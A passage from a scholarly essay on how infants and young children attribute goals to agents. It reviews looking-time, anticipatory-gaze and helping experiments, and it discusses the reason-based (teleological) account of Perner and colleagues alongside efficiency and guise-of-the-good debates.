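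The variation seems to have helped, but it is not obvious why. If both ways round were equally long, changing sides didn't save the box any effort or correct for anything, so neither the cybernetic account nor the principle of efficiency alone explains why it helped. Csibra and Gergely's view that variability is a sign of choice fits better. A box that always goes left might be running on a track, in which case its detour would not be an action. Once the box has gone both ways, an infant has some reason to treat its movements as actions and ask what they are for.

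Hernik and Southgate draw a similar conclusion from Csibra's study and from Biro and Leslie (2007), *Infants' perception of goal-directed action*. For younger infants, they write, an action's efficiency or the agent's choice of one object over another is a sufficient cue to a goal only if the action also varies. An earlier conference poster by Biro and Glanville reported that infants of 6, 9 and 12 months attributed a goal to a paper tube that poked a toy from different angles. But the toy also swayed when the tube poked it, so the variation may not explain the result.

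A visible effect on the toy can lead infants to attribute a goal even when the action doesn't vary. In 1999 Woodward found that 6- and 9-month-olds did not attribute a goal to a hand that dropped onto a toy with its back downwards and stayed there. Király and colleagues repeated her procedure, except that the back of the hand then pushed the toy to a new spot. They tested 16 infants at each of three ages. After the toys changed places, 12 of the 8-month-olds and 14 of the 10-month-olds, but only 7 of the 6-month-olds, looked longer when the hand pushed the other toy.

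The difference between the age groups was not significant, though it looks like a change with age. The youngest infants may also have had trouble telling apart the toys, which differed clearly only in shape. Király and colleagues cite a follow-up with more distinct toys, in which 6-month-olds did attribute a goal.

The hand took the same path every time, so the study appears to show goal attribution without equifinality. Király and colleagues think the infants already knew from everyday life that hands vary their actions. As support, they point out that 6-month-olds did not attribute a goal to a mechanical claw, even though it moved a toy just as visibly. They also compare the claw to a dripping tap. The drops eventually fill the sink, but nobody thinks they are trying to, because they fall the same way whatever happens.

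The appeal to what infants already know is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Whether or not infants attribute a goal to an unvaried action, a defender can explain the result by saying that they had, or had not, seen the agent vary its actions before. Using new agents, such as the box and the claw, avoids this problem because the experimenter controls everything the infant has seen them do.

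### Reaches for an object and reaches for a place

Variation in an agent's actions can show which of several outcomes is the goal, as well as suggesting that the agent has one. The 3-month-olds studied by Woo and colleagues learned whether a particular person was reaching for an object or for a place. Infants this age can't yet reach for and grasp objects, so they could not have relied on their own experience of doing so.

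In every experiment the objects changed colour and a bell rang when the hand touched one of them. The infants then saw the objects in new positions.

| Experiment | Infants | What they saw before the test | Looking time for a different object | Looking time for a different place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Reaches for one object in one place | 22.0 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
| 2 | 24 | Reaches for one object in two places | 13.2 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
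| 3 | 24 | Reaches for two objects in one place | 7.3 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| 4 | 24 | As in 3, but from a different seat than in the test | 9.3 seconds | 15.0 seconds |
| 5 | 24 | An arm falling on one object in two places | 11.4 seconds | 11.6 seconds |

The first experiment used the same ambiguous reach as Woodward's, and the infants showed no preference. In the second, they looked longer when the actor switched to another object, and in the third, when he switched to another place. The fourth experiment tested whether the infants in the third had learned a place or just an arm movement. The actor moved to a new seat before the test, so his arm followed a new path whichever object he reached for. The infants still looked longer when he reached to a different place.

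The efficiency account can explain why the first group was undecided. A straight reach is equally efficient for getting to the toy and to the place where it lies, so efficiency doesn't favor either goal. In inverse planning terms, the likelihoods are equal and the infant must rely on her prior. Woo and colleagues suggest that 3-month-olds have no strong prior, whereas older infants have learned that reaches are usually for objects. If so, only the older infants should be surprised when the hand goes to another toy.

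Moving the toy separates the two possible goals, as the lamp beside Ada's thermometer did. Suppose the hand follows the toy with probability 0.8 if the toy is the goal and 0.2 if the place is. A 3-month-old who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the toy is the goal would raise it to 0.8 after seeing one such reach and to about 0.94 after two. The cybernetic account would lead to the same conclusion, because the person keeps reaching the toy after it has moved.

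The fifth experiment shows that the infants in the second had learned more than which object a hand touches before the lights and bell. The actor looked away and let his arm drop, and the back of his hand landed on the same object in both places. The contact and its effects were the same, but the infants showed no preference at the test. Something about the movement therefore matters as well as the recurring outcome, but the experiment can't show what, because the actor's gaze, the control of his arm and the side of his hand all changed together.

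The contrast between the first two experiments calls for some caution. Woo and colleagues ran the first in a laboratory and the rest over video calls during the pandemic, with a different actor and setting, and the difference between the first two results was only just significant (p = 0.049). The third and fourth experiments make the general finding more secure because, in both, infants saw evidence that the goal was a place and learned it.

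### Infants who look towards the old path

Studies of anticipatory gaze give weaker evidence that infants infer goals. In 2012 Erin Cannon and Woodward reported that 11-month-olds who had seen a hand grasp one of two toys looked ahead to the same toy after the toys had changed places. But in the same year Moritz Daum and colleagues found that 9- and 12-month-olds watching a cartoon fish looked towards its old path, and only 3-year-olds and adults looked towards its goal.

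Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to find out why the results differed. In their first study, they tested 144 infants aged 12 months in five experiments, which began with the fish and moved step by step closer to Cannon and Woodward's version. The last used a filmed hand, a frog and a ball, with timing copied from the original. The infants showed no preference for the goal in any of the five experiments. Overall, they looked ahead to the old location 311 times and to the old object 189 times.

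A second study, in another laboratory, tested 34 infants aged 11 months, 35 children aged 32 months and 35 adults. They watched both a human hand and a cartoon pig that walked along a forked path. The 11-month-olds looked to the old path with the pig but had no preference with the hand. The 32-month-olds looked to the old location in both cases. When Ganglmayer and colleagues pooled the six experiments with 11- and 12-month-olds (178 infants), they found a small to medium bias towards the location (r = −0.24), though it was not significant in every individual experiment.

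In a 2011 study on frequency and teleological reasoning, Markus Paulus and his colleagues reported that 9-month-olds used the path an agent had chosen before to predict which path it would choose next. These results fit the view of Perner, Schlicht and colleagues that infants in their first year track what agents usually do.

The results of Ganglmayer and colleagues count less against equifinality than they seem to, because the infants never saw an agent reach one outcome by different actions. Before each test, the agent took the same route to the same object in the same place. In the first experiment by Woo and colleagues, 3-month-olds saw the same kind of evidence, and it left them undecided. Ganglmayer and colleagues mention later work by Paulus in which the goal's position changed from time to time as an agent walked to it, and children then anticipated the goal.

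A look towards the old location may also mean either that the infant expects the old movement or that she has taken the place to be the goal. The hand's starting point stayed the same, so the old path always led to the old place. Separating the two explanations would have required a change like the new seat in the 3-month-olds' fourth experiment. The results challenge the claim that infants near their first birthday automatically expect a hand to follow an object, but they don't show that these infants anticipate paths instead of goals.

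The adults' results raise a further doubt about the method. Adults looked towards the pig's goal, but with the hand they looked to the old location, as the 32-month-olds did, even though adults can surely understand that a hand is reaching for a ball. Perhaps the quickest guess about where a hand will go relies on where it went last time, even in people who would give a different answer if asked. Ganglmayer and colleagues also suggest that a lone hand filmed from above gives too little context, since studies that showed the whole person have reported goal anticipation in infants.

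Looking times and anticipatory gazes may therefore measure different things. An infant could fail to predict where a hand will go and still notice, once it arrives, that its destination doesn't fit what it was doing before. Daum and colleagues described this kind of dissociation between the two measures. It would mean that infants' early understanding of goals helps them more in interpreting an action afterwards than in following it as it happens.

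### How well the efficiency result holds up

The failure to replicate Cannon and Woodward concerns objects and paths, and has little bearing on the jumping ball. Wik's thesis addresses the jumping ball with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. The thesis is not a journal article, and Hernik, who is involved in the debate, supervised it at UiT The Arctic University of Norway.

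Wik combined 36 conditions, with 737 infants, in which an agent first acted efficiently and could then continue an action that had become wasteful. Infants looked longer at the wasteful action by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. In 17 control conditions with 283 infants, the agent had been inefficient from the start, and the average difference was close to zero (−0.07 standard deviations). This supports the efficiency account over the idea that infants just find indirect movements more interesting.

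The effect varied a lot around the average. It was 0.19 at about 3.5 months, too small to distinguish from zero, then 0.57 at 6 to 7 months, 0.32 at 8 to 10 months and 0.83 at 12 to 14 months. Age explained some of the differences between studies, but most remained unexplained. Wik also tested the infants' sex and the number of habituation trials, but not whether the agent's route had varied, which is the most relevant factor here.

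There are also signs of publication bias. If researchers published all their results, small studies should scatter evenly around the average, but in this set the smaller studies tended to report larger effects. One of the largest came from a study of only 14 infants. Wik suspects that small studies with weak results stayed unpublished, but still considers 0.43 a good estimate because the thesis included a broad range of conditions. That seems optimistic, and the true effect is probably smaller, because a broad range of published studies can't make up for missing unpublished ones.

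It is also unclear what infants infer about an agent that has acted inefficiently. The control conditions suggest that they stop predicting what it will do. However, Liu and Spelke found that 6-month-olds who had seen an agent jump needlessly expected it to save effort once it had something to jump over. In a third study, described by Király and colleagues, a shape kept taking the longer of two routes to its target. When a change in the layout opened a new shortcut, 12-month-olds looked longer if the shape took the shortcut than if it kept going the old way. They seem to have inferred that the shape acted out of habit.

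Perhaps infants use both kinds of expectation, and rely on habit when their expectation of efficiency has failed. This would fit the third study and the results of Paulus and colleagues, but it would not explain why most control groups showed no expectation.

### Whether the infants saw anything good about the outcome

Most of these displays don't show infants why the outcome would be worth reaching. In Hernik and Southgate's display, for example, a block ends up beside a cylinder and nothing further happens. If 9-month-olds can take this to be the block's goal, they can apparently understand a goal without seeing why it is worth reaching, which is consistent with both the cybernetic and the efficiency accounts. Perner, Schlicht and colleagues can accept this, because they don't expect infants of that age to be sensitive to reasons.

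The infants may have attributed value to the outcome themselves. Wik points out that an adult might see the large ball in the 1995 display as encouraging the small one to jump, and an infant might likewise see the two as wanting to be together. This is less plausible for the flying ball in the 1999 version, which showed no sign of life, or for a block approaching a cylinder. But looking times can't show whether the infants thought the cylinder was nice to be near.

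In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) showed 3-month-olds a person reaching over a barrier towards a ball. The infants later expected her to reach efficiently if her touch had made the ball light up and play a sound, but not if her hand had stopped short and the ball had lit up by itself. The researchers took the lights as evidence that the reach had caused a change. But the lights and sound also make the ball more fun, and on the reason-based account, causing something good gives an action its point.

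An experiment could separate these readings by having the reach cause an equally noticeable change for the worse, such as a bright, musical ball going dark and silent when the hand touches it. If 3-month-olds still expected an efficient reach, a visible effect would be enough to produce that expectation. If they expected one only when the ball lit up, the appeal of the outcome would seem to matter much earlier than 18 months.

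## Whether young children see goals as worth pursuing

Suppose a child watches Ada haul a cooler up from the cellar. The child might infer from the effort that Ada badly wants a cool room. The child might also expect Ada to choose the better of two outcomes, such as cooling the whole flat instead of one room if both took the same work. Or the child might see for herself that a cool room is good to have on a hot day.

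Seeing an outcome as good and telling how much an agent wants it are different abilities, although either could pass for an understanding of value. If Ada worked just as hard to bring her room to 41 °C, a child could tell that she wanted it very much and still see nothing good about it. On the reason-based account, understanding a goal includes seeing its appeal. To support this claim about children, Perner and his colleagues need evidence that children see outcomes as good.

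### Inferring value from effort

Well before 18 months, infants can apparently tell how much an agent wants something. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed infants an agent that reached two goals equally often, so infants could judge its preference only from the effort it made for each. According to Liu (2022), the agent made a small effort to reach one goal but refused to make a medium effort for it, while it made a greater effort for the other goal. The infants then expected the agent to prefer the goal it had worked harder to reach.

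The refusal is important because it limits how much the first goal can be worth to the agent. Suppose the low cost is 1 unit, the medium cost is 2, and the agent acts only when the reward is greater than the cost. If it accepts a cost of 1 for the first goal but refuses a cost of 2, that goal must be worth more than 1 unit but no more than 2. If it accepts a cost of 2 for the second goal, that goal must be worth more than 2. Without the refusal, the first goal could be worth as much as the second, or more.

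The infants may have used a simpler rule, such as that agents like whatever they work hardest for. But they were not just responding to one kind of movement, because the effort required depended on height in one experiment, on width in another and on the steepness of a slope in the third.

This result is hard to explain if, as Perner, Schlicht and colleagues hold, infants under 12 months only expect agents to do what they usually do. The agent had gone to both goals equally often, so its past visits gave no reason to expect one over the other.

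However, the infants need not have seen anything good about either goal. They inferred how much the agent valued each one from its actions, and they could have done the same if it had worked hardest to reach an empty corner. Inverse planning explains this inference without assuming that infants judge whether the outcome is good. In their final report to the FWF, Perner's group in Salzburg say they discredited interpretations of existing findings as evidence that infants appreciate the goodness of goals before about 18 months. They don't name the findings, but Liu and colleagues' result would not by itself support such an interpretation.

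### Expecting an agent to choose the better outcome

Five-year-olds who see someone take a cracker when a cookie is equally close, but take the cookie when it is closer, infer that she likes crackers better but won't go much out of her way for one. To infer this, they have to compare the two outcomes by both how good they are and how much effort they take.

Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues (2020), in *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?*, tested whether 10-month-olds could use this kind of reasoning to predict a choice. In their first experiment, 24 infants watched a blue character approach one kind of fruit, such as a banana, eight times and ignore another. The character then had a choice between one banana and three. Infants of this age crawl towards the larger of two amounts of crackers, so they seem to want more for themselves. If they expected the character to want more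 too, they should have looked longer when it went to the single banana.

Two further experiments, each with 24 infants, kept the outcomes the same and varied the effort needed to reach them. The character jumped over a low wall or a high wall to reach a banana. It then faced both walls, with a banana behind each. Infants who expected it to save effort should have looked longer when it chose the high wall. The last experiment repeated the second without the sound effects, which might have kept drawing the infants' attention back to the screen.

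| Choice | Looking time when the character chose the better or cheaper option | Looking time when it chose the other option |
|---|---|---|
| Three bananas or one | 19.3 seconds | 15.0 seconds |
| Low wall or high wall, with sound | 27.1 seconds | 29.9 seconds |
| Low wall or high wall, without sound | 25.5 seconds | 21.0 seconds |

In the first experiment, the infants looked longer when the character took more bananas, the opposite of the prediction. The evidence that this difference was real is mixed. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses fit the data, was 73, strongly favouring a difference, but a conventional test fell just short of significance (p = 0.058). Neither experiment with the walls clearly supported the prediction, and together they showed no difference between the two choices.

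Schlingloff and colleagues suggest several explanations for the first result. The infants may not have assumed that three bananas are worth more to an agent than one. The group of three may have distracted them because it was new. The infants may also never have treated the original scene as a choice. If they ignored the strawberry and took the character's goal to be reaching a banana, a group of three bananas would have looked like a different goal.

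The banana experiment is more relevant to the reason-based account than the experiments on effort are, because the infants had to predict what the agent would do from how good an outcome was. Schlingloff and colleagues point out that a newcomer often can't see what an agent gets from an outcome, so effort may be a more reliable guide to the outcome's value. An infant who relied on effort would infer an outcome's value from seeing agents pursue it, but would not use value to predict what agents will pursue. The reason-based account requires such predictions, although Perner and his colleagues do not expect them at 10 months.

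The high wall poses a different problem, because infants may have thought that the banana behind it must be especially good if the character was willing to jump so high to get it. The character never jumped higher than it needed to, so its jump was an efficient way to get that particular banana, even if it was a wasteful way to get just any banana.

Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues (2024), in *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, tried to avoid this problem by testing what infants predict before the agent chooses. They also tested older infants, 48 in all, aged 14 to 16 months. The infants watched an agent go through an opening in a wall to reach a ball, which was sometimes near and sometimes far. Then both openings and both balls appeared, and the video froze just as the agent set off.

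Of the time the infants spent looking at the two balls, 61 per cent went to the one nearer the agent, reliably more than half. When the openings appeared without balls, 54 per cent went to the nearer opening, which was not reliably more than half. This suggests that the infants were thinking about what the agent wanted to reach, not just looking at whatever was closest to it. But a direct comparison of the two conditions showed no evidence of a difference (a Bayes factor of 0.8). The researchers had planned both analyses in advance, and only the first supported their prediction.

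The researchers give the direct comparison too little weight. If their explanation is right, infants should prefer the nearer side more strongly when the balls are there, but the preference was not reliably stronger. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues also accept that infants may have searched for any ball near the agent and stopped at the first one they found. They suggest placing the nearest ball where it would take the longest path to reach. Infants who compare the effort needed to reach each ball should then look towards the one that is further away.

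An earlier study provides some support for the researchers' interpretation. In 2013, Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon found that 16-month-olds looked longer when a person chose the object that took more steps to get, although an identical one was easier to reach. Infants in their second year probably have some expectation that people will choose the easier option. But the two objects in each of these studies were equally good, so the infants only had to compare how hard each was to get. They could have done this without any idea of why someone would want a ball.

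### The ball that should have had a reason

None of these experiments tested whether the infants saw the outcome as good. Perner and his colleagues in Salzburg designed their two-ball test to find out. They expected infants from about 18 months to take more interest in where the intentional ball stopped than in where the rolling ball stopped, because only the intentional ball would seem to have a reason to go there.

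In their final report to the FWF, they call the test unsatisfactory and say it "remains under construction". They don't explain what went wrong, and none of the project's listed publications refers to the experiment in its title.

In *Prosocial teleology*, a talk at a workshop in Coventry in March 2024, Perner and Krämer (2024) were still asking whether infants' helping depends on understanding value and instrumental reasons. They do not appear to have published an answer since. The failure of the test leaves the reason-based account without direct support for its most distinctive prediction about infants, though it is not evidence against the account.

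A successful test would also have to rule out simpler reasons for looking at the intentional ball's end point. An infant might look there because she expects the ball to move again. Removing both balls before measuring her interest in the two places would reduce this problem, though she might still look there because she wonders where the ball went.

Another test could show infants an agent who works hard to reach one closed box but makes little effort to reach another, then let the infants open one box themselves. If 10-month-olds could tell which box the agent preferred but only 18-month-olds chose it for themselves, this would suggest that the older infants had begun to treat the agent's effort as a sign that the box contained something good. A theorist who treats value as a prior could still say that the older infants had only learned that agents tend to pursue things that infants like.

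### Helping as evidence of shared reasons

Since no direct test has worked, supporters of the reason-based account must rely more on evidence from spontaneous helping. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that when an adult drops something and strains to reach it, infants as young as 14 to 18 months will walk over, pick it up and return it.

Roessler and Perner think that infants understand other people's goals in the same terms as their own, as features of a situation that give people reasons to act. They illustrate this with an imitation experiment in which an adult switches on a light by pressing it with her head. Infants tend to copy this strange method if the adult's hands are free, but not if she is using them to hold a blanket around herself.

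On this view, the infant works out why the adult used her head and whether the same reason applies to the infant herself. Holding a blanket is a good reason for the adult to use her head, but not for an infant with free hands. If the adult's hands are also free, the infant may assume that using the head is the proper way to operate the light. The infant then has the same reason to use her own head, because making the light come on is fun for her too.

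Roessler and Perner explain helping in a similar way. If an adult needs a pen that has fallen under the table, the infant may see a reason to get the pen herself. She may also see a reason to help the adult reach it, for example by moving a chair out of the way. An infant who understands why the adult is reaching therefore already has a reason to help. Psychologists more often treat understanding goals and wanting to help as separate abilities that an infant must develop before she can help.

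An infant returning a pen does not settle which view is right. *Goal Slippage* (Michael and Székely, 2017) discusses models on which identifying another person's goal leads an infant to adopt it as her own. She might then return the pen without considering what was good about the adult having it. Other psychologists have asked whether 18-month-olds help because they care about the other person, want approval, or enjoy joining in.

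In reply to the last suggestion, Roessler and Perner say that infants can respond to someone's practical needs before they can deal with her emotional ones. Margarita Svetlova and colleagues compared children of 18 and 30 months and found that they reliably helped people to complete actions at a somewhat younger age than they helped people in distress. This order fits Roessler and Perner's reply, but it would also make sense if younger children found it easier to join in with an action than to work out how to comfort someone.

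The difference between adopting a goal and seeing a reason to help should affect what an infant does when there is more than one way to be useful. Suppose a woman drops a brick while building a tower. An infant who has merely adopted her goal should be satisfied to put the brick on the tower. An infant who wants to help the woman should also be willing to hand it to her, especially if the woman enjoys building the tower on her own.

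### Understanding a reach without knowing how to help

If understanding a person's goal is enough to give an infant a reason to help, infants who know which of two objects she wants should tend to hand her that one. In *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, Hobbs and Spelke (2015) found that 14-month-olds often didn't, although they seemed to understand the person's earlier reaches.

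In the first of five experiments, 18 infants aged 14 months watched a woman repeatedly reach for either a ball or a teddy bear. After the toys changed places, the infants looked longer if she reached for the other toy, as younger infants had done in Woodward's original study. Apparently, they saw the first toy as her goal.

In the other experiments, children could help the woman. She again reached for one of two objects. The objects then moved out of her reach and, in most experiments, out of her sight. A tray brought them within the child's reach, and the woman held out her hand and asked for help. Each child had four chances to give her an object.

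| Age | How the child could tell which object she wanted | Children whose first gift was that object | Result over four trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | Three earlier reaches | 6 of 18 | No reliable preference |
| 24 months | Three earlier reaches | 10 of 18 | Gave the wanted object more often |
| 14 months | At least six earlier reaches | 10 of 18 | No reliable preference |
| 14 months | A reach during the request, for the same object as before | 13 of 18 | Gave the wanted object more often |
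| 14 months | A reach during the request, for a different object | 11 of 18 | Gave the wanted object more often |

In the first helping experiment, the 14-month-olds handed the woman an object on 72 per cent of the trials, but they gave her the wrong one slightly more often than the right one. Seeing her reach more times beforehand did not reliably improve their choices. They chose correctly much more often when she could see both objects and reached towards one while asking. Which object she had reached for earlier then made no reliable difference.

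Warneken and Tomasello found a similar limit in 2007. Infants of 14 months would hand an adult an object he was straining to reach. But when he had been stacking books and one fell off, they did not reliably put it back on the pile. In that case they could no longer tell what to do from his current action and had to use what he had been doing before.

The evidence for a change by 24 months is weaker than the table might suggest. Older children gave the right object more often over all four trials, and their pattern differed reliably from that of 14-month-olds who had seen the same three reaches. But the age groups did not differ reliably on the first gift. The 14-month-olds who saw more reaches also leaned towards the right object, and a group of 18 children was too small to rule out a modest ability to use what they had seen. Hobbs and Spelke did not test 18-month-olds, so their results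 are compatible with a change at that age but do not show one.

These results are a problem for the reason-based account if the looking times show that 14-month-olds understand a goal in its full sense. Roessler and Perner could deny that they do, since an infant may expect a hand to go to the bear without seeing any reason for it to go there, and would then have no reason to give the woman the bear. It is harder for Roessler and Perner to explain why 14-month-olds do help when the woman is still reaching. If these infants help because they see a reason, children must begin to see reasons before 18 months. If something else leads them to help, then helping is weaker evidence for the account at 18 months too.

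### What else changes in the second year

One rival explanation is that infants become more motivated to help. The rate of giving rose from 72 per cent at 14 months to 96 per cent at 24 months in the two experiments with the same procedure. Across the helping experiments, Hobbs and Spelke also excluded 28 of the 112 children tested at 14 months and 4 of the 25 tested at 24 months because these children would not give any objects. So their claim that 14-month-olds were motivated to help applies mainly to the infants who remained.

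Motivation doesn't easily explain why the remaining infants gave the wrong object. When the woman reached for the toy she had held before, they tended to give her that one, which they probably wouldn't have done if they wanted to see her play with something new or thought she would like the other toy better. Hobbs and Spelke conclude that at least part of the change must be in what children understand or can work out, and their final experiment supports this.

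This does not show that children begin to understand value. Hobbs and Spelke suggest that younger infants may not realise that a person still wants the same thing after the situation has changed. Their first experiment is some evidence against this, because infants expected the woman to keep reaching for the same toy after the toys had moved. But she could see the toys in that experiment, whereas they were out of her sight in the helping experiments where 14-month-olds showed no reliable preference. Infants might think that a goal guides a person's current action without expecting the goal to last.

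Another possibility is that infants have to learn how steps connect to goals. *How to Help Best* describes a change at around 12 months. Before then, infants who see someone open a box tend to take the open box as her goal. Later, they understand that she may be opening it to get what is inside. Similarly, younger infants would think that Ada wants the window open, while older ones would realise that she opens it to cool the room.

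This change affects how infants judge help. In *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, Woo (2023) showed infants a character who tried and failed to open one of two boxes, each containing a toy. The toys then switched places, and two helpers each opened a different box. Infants who thought the character wanted the toy should prefer the helper who opened the box it was now in, while those who thought he only wanted a certain box open should prefer the other helper. The 8-month-olds and 15-month-olds differed in how they judged the helpers, consistent with this change in their understanding.

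An infant can understand such steps without seeing the toy's appeal. She only needs to understand that opening the box is a means to having the toy. However, this change seems to begin too early to explain the whole difference between 14 and 24 months. Hobbs and Spelke think a further change may come later, when children understand that one person can aim to help another person reach a goal.

*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) reports that preschoolers recognised that someone who reduced another agent's effort had helped, but when they helped, they did not choose the way that would save the other agent the most effort. Acting on an idea may require memory and self-control that judging someone else's action does not. This is a good reason not to infer from poor helping at 14 months that infants lack the relevant understanding.

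Evidence also suggests that 14-month-olds see some outcomes as good for other people. In 1997, Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik had an adult show children that she liked a food they did not. When she asked for some food, 18-month-olds tended to give her the food she liked, whereas 14-month-olds gave her the food they preferred themselves. The younger children may have thought that a tasty food would be good for anyone. If so, children already see outcomes as good at 14 months, and by 18 months they have begun to understand that different things are good for different people.

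That would fit Roessler and Perner's idea that children start with a shared world of reasons, although it would put the start earlier than the Salzburg researchers predicted. But the 14-month-olds may simply have picked up the food that attracted them when the adult held out her hand. Later studies also found the older children's success was fragile. In a study by Lili Ma and Fei Xu, an adult took six boring objects from a jar that contained mostly interesting ones. The 22-month-olds inferred that she preferred the boring kind and gave her one, but 16-month-olds did not reliably do so.

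A better test of the reason-based explanation would vary only the appeal of the outcome. An adult could reach equally hard for a cup she needs to drink from and for a cup with no apparent purpose. If children begin to help because they see what is good about a goal, 18-month-olds should be more willing to give her the cup when she is thirsty. If they help because they have adopted her goal or learned how to complete an action, the cup's purpose should make little difference.

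## Goals in which the observer sees nothing good

People often identify goals in which they see nothing good. A police officer can tell that a man at a back door is trying to steal, a chess player can tell that her opponent is after her queen, and a passer-by can tell that a child hopping along the pavement is avoiding the cracks. On the reason-based account, understanding a goal includes seeing its appeal, so these cases need explaining.

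Some of these goals are easier to infer than they look, because an observer can see that an outcome is good for the agent without approving of it. A police officer, for example, can see that stolen money is good for a thief because he can spend it. The goal is harder to infer when the outcome doesn't seem good even for the agent, as when Ada heats her room to 41 °C for no evident purpose.

### A saucer of mud

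According to the view philosophers call "the guise of the good", people want things only because they see something good in them. Elizabeth Anscombe defended a version of this view in *Intention* (1957). She imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, replies that he just wants it. Anscombe thought a listener who took him seriously would try to find out what was desirable about the mud, for example whether it symbolized something or he enjoyed it.

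Michael Stocker argued in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) against the view that people desire only what they see as good. A person who is exhausted or in despair can see that something is good and not want it at all, and people sometimes want to do harm because it is harmful. David Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good* (1992), discussed Milton's Satan, who says "Evil, be thou my good". Anscombe had suggested that even Satan sees something good in choosing evil, because it is a refusal to submit. Velleman objected that this turns Satan into a lover of the good. In his view, to desire something is to regard it as something to bring about, which doesn't require thinking it good.

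Defenders of the guise of the good usually reply that their view only requires people to see some good in what they pursue. Someone in despair who sees good in things but does nothing is therefore not a counterexample. When someone pursues harm, defenders look for a smaller good that the person sees in it, such as the satisfaction of revenge. But if every attraction counts as seeing some good, no example could show the view to be wrong.

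This debate is about what the agent sees in a goal, whereas the reason-based account is about what the observer sees in it. Even if Velleman is right about Satan, observers might still need to see something good in a goal to understand it, and then they would not understand Satan. But observers do seem to understand many people whose values they don't share, so the account has to explain how.

### Reasoning from how things look to the agent

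Perner and colleagues' explanation began as a way to deal with mistakes about facts. They use "pure teleology" to mean explaining an action by the facts that give good reason for it, regardless of how the agent sees them. This fails when the agent is misinformed. In the false-belief test that Heinz Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983, a boy called Max puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a green one. Children are asked where Max will look for it. Most children under about four choose the green cupboard, where he has good reason to look because the chocolate is there. Older children choose the blue one.

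Perner and Roessler suggest that the older children still reason about what there is good reason to do, but from within Max's perspective, which they call teleology-in-perspective. The child starts with a record of what Max has had access to. Max didn't see his mother move the chocolate, so in the record it is still in the blue cupboard. The child then supposes, contrary to fact, that the record is correct. If it were, there would be good reason to look in the blue cupboard, so the child expects Max to look there. She can compile the record from facts about where Max was and what happened there, so she doesn't have to imagine being him.

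An observer can infer goals in the same way. Suppose Ada notices at noon that it is cool outside, then works in a back room while a hot wind starts. When she comes out and opens the window, the room gets hotter. The observer's record for Ada still has cool air outside. If the air were still cool, opening the window would be a good way to cool the room, so he can infer that her goal is a cool room even though her action has the opposite effect. Csibra and Gergely's suggestion that children apply the principle of rational action to a fictional world has the same structure, except that the observer looks for an efficient action instead of a good reason.

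Pierre Jacob writes in *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?* that teleology-in-perspective matches Davidson's picture, in which an agent's reason is also a mental cause. The account may then seem to have become the ordinary view that people explain actions by beliefs and desires. Perner and colleagues accept that observers refer to beliefs when agents make mistakes, but they maintain that a belief explains an action only because it would give the agent a good reason if it were true. Their account therefore still differs from a theory on which beliefs and desires simply tend to produce certain behaviour.

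They apply the same method to values. In their example, someone goes to the cafeteria because she wrongly thinks that eating three full meals a day is good for her, although her doctor has told her otherwise. The observer can suppose that she is right and see that she would then have a reason to go.

But it is less clear how the observer knows which value to suppose. In Max's case the observer can tell from the record, which leaves out the event he missed. Ada, however, may have missed nothing when she heats her room to 41 °C. The observer would think to suppose that 41 °C is worth having only because he had already used equifinality or efficiency to work out from her varied actions that she was aiming at it. Perner and colleagues say that their method of working out someone's perspective covers only the typical tests given to children, and they allow that observers could borrow other methods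 from rival theories.

### Taking beads from another player

Competition gives children a reason to think about goals opposed to their own. Psychologists have commonly thought that children understand desires well before they understand beliefs. If so, children should understand that two players want incompatible things before they can pass a false-belief test. Perner and Roessler predicted instead that the two abilities would appear together, because both require understanding a difference in perspective.

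Priewasser, Roessler and Perner tested this in 2013 with a game in which three children took turns throwing dice and collecting beads. The first to fill her stack won. The researchers told the children that they could take beads from a common supply or from another player. According to Perner and colleagues, children who passed a false-belief test took beads from other players two and a half times as often as those who failed.

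On their interpretation, the younger children didn't see the point of taking another player's beads. A pure teleologist treats goals as objectively desirable, and it can't be objectively desirable both for a player to fill her stack and for someone else to stop her.

Scientia's *Revealing Human Nature Through Early Competition* (2017), an article partly funded by the researchers' own centre, describes a related test that was still in progress. One puppet wanted to drive food to some animals, and another wanted to stop it. The driver could take a short road, which the other puppet could block with a gate, or a longer road with no gate. Children who had passed a false-belief test said the driver should take the longer road, while those who had failed chose the short one. The researchers also examined more than 100 board games, and the manufacturers' recommended ages fitted the researchers'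 predictions about when children can understand competition and sabotage.

The results fit the prediction, but the account may not require that prediction. A full stack could be good for the player who owns it and bad for her rivals without any difference in perspective, just as rain is bad for Max and good for a frog. A pure teleologist could then understand why one player collects beads and another takes them away. Perner and Roessler might answer that reasons are public, so the child also sees a reason to help her rival. But a child who sees reasons for both actions can still understand why each player acts as she does.

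The link with the false-belief test could also have other explanations. A child who takes a rival's beads has to pay attention to another player's progress and may have to overcome a reluctance to take things from people. Children could get better at this and at false-belief tests as they get older without one ability depending on the other.

In a study by Etsuko Haryu and Mutsumi Imai, a puppet asked children for "the heku", a made-up word, and they could give it either an apple or a strange inedible object. Most children gave it the strange object. When they heard beforehand that the puppet was very hungry, most five-year-olds gave it the apple, but younger children still gave it the strange object. The younger children's choice is hard for the reason-based account to explain, because the puppet's hunger seems to be a public reason to give it food. Perner and colleagues reply that a second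 name for an object involves a second perspective, so younger children cannot think of an apple as a heku. In support, they cite a later study in which only children who passed a false-belief test preferred to give the apple. Their reply may explain the younger children's choices, but it concerns children's understanding of names more than of values.

### The sweets on the upper shelf

If children work out what a mistaken person will do by reasoning from a false supposition, they should make the same errors they make in other counterfactual reasoning. Eva Rafetseder and her colleagues had found a problem that children get wrong for years after they can pass the false-belief test. In the story, a mother puts sweets on an upper or a lower shelf. Her tall son takes any sweets he finds to his room. Her small daughter takes them to hers but can't reach the upper shelf.

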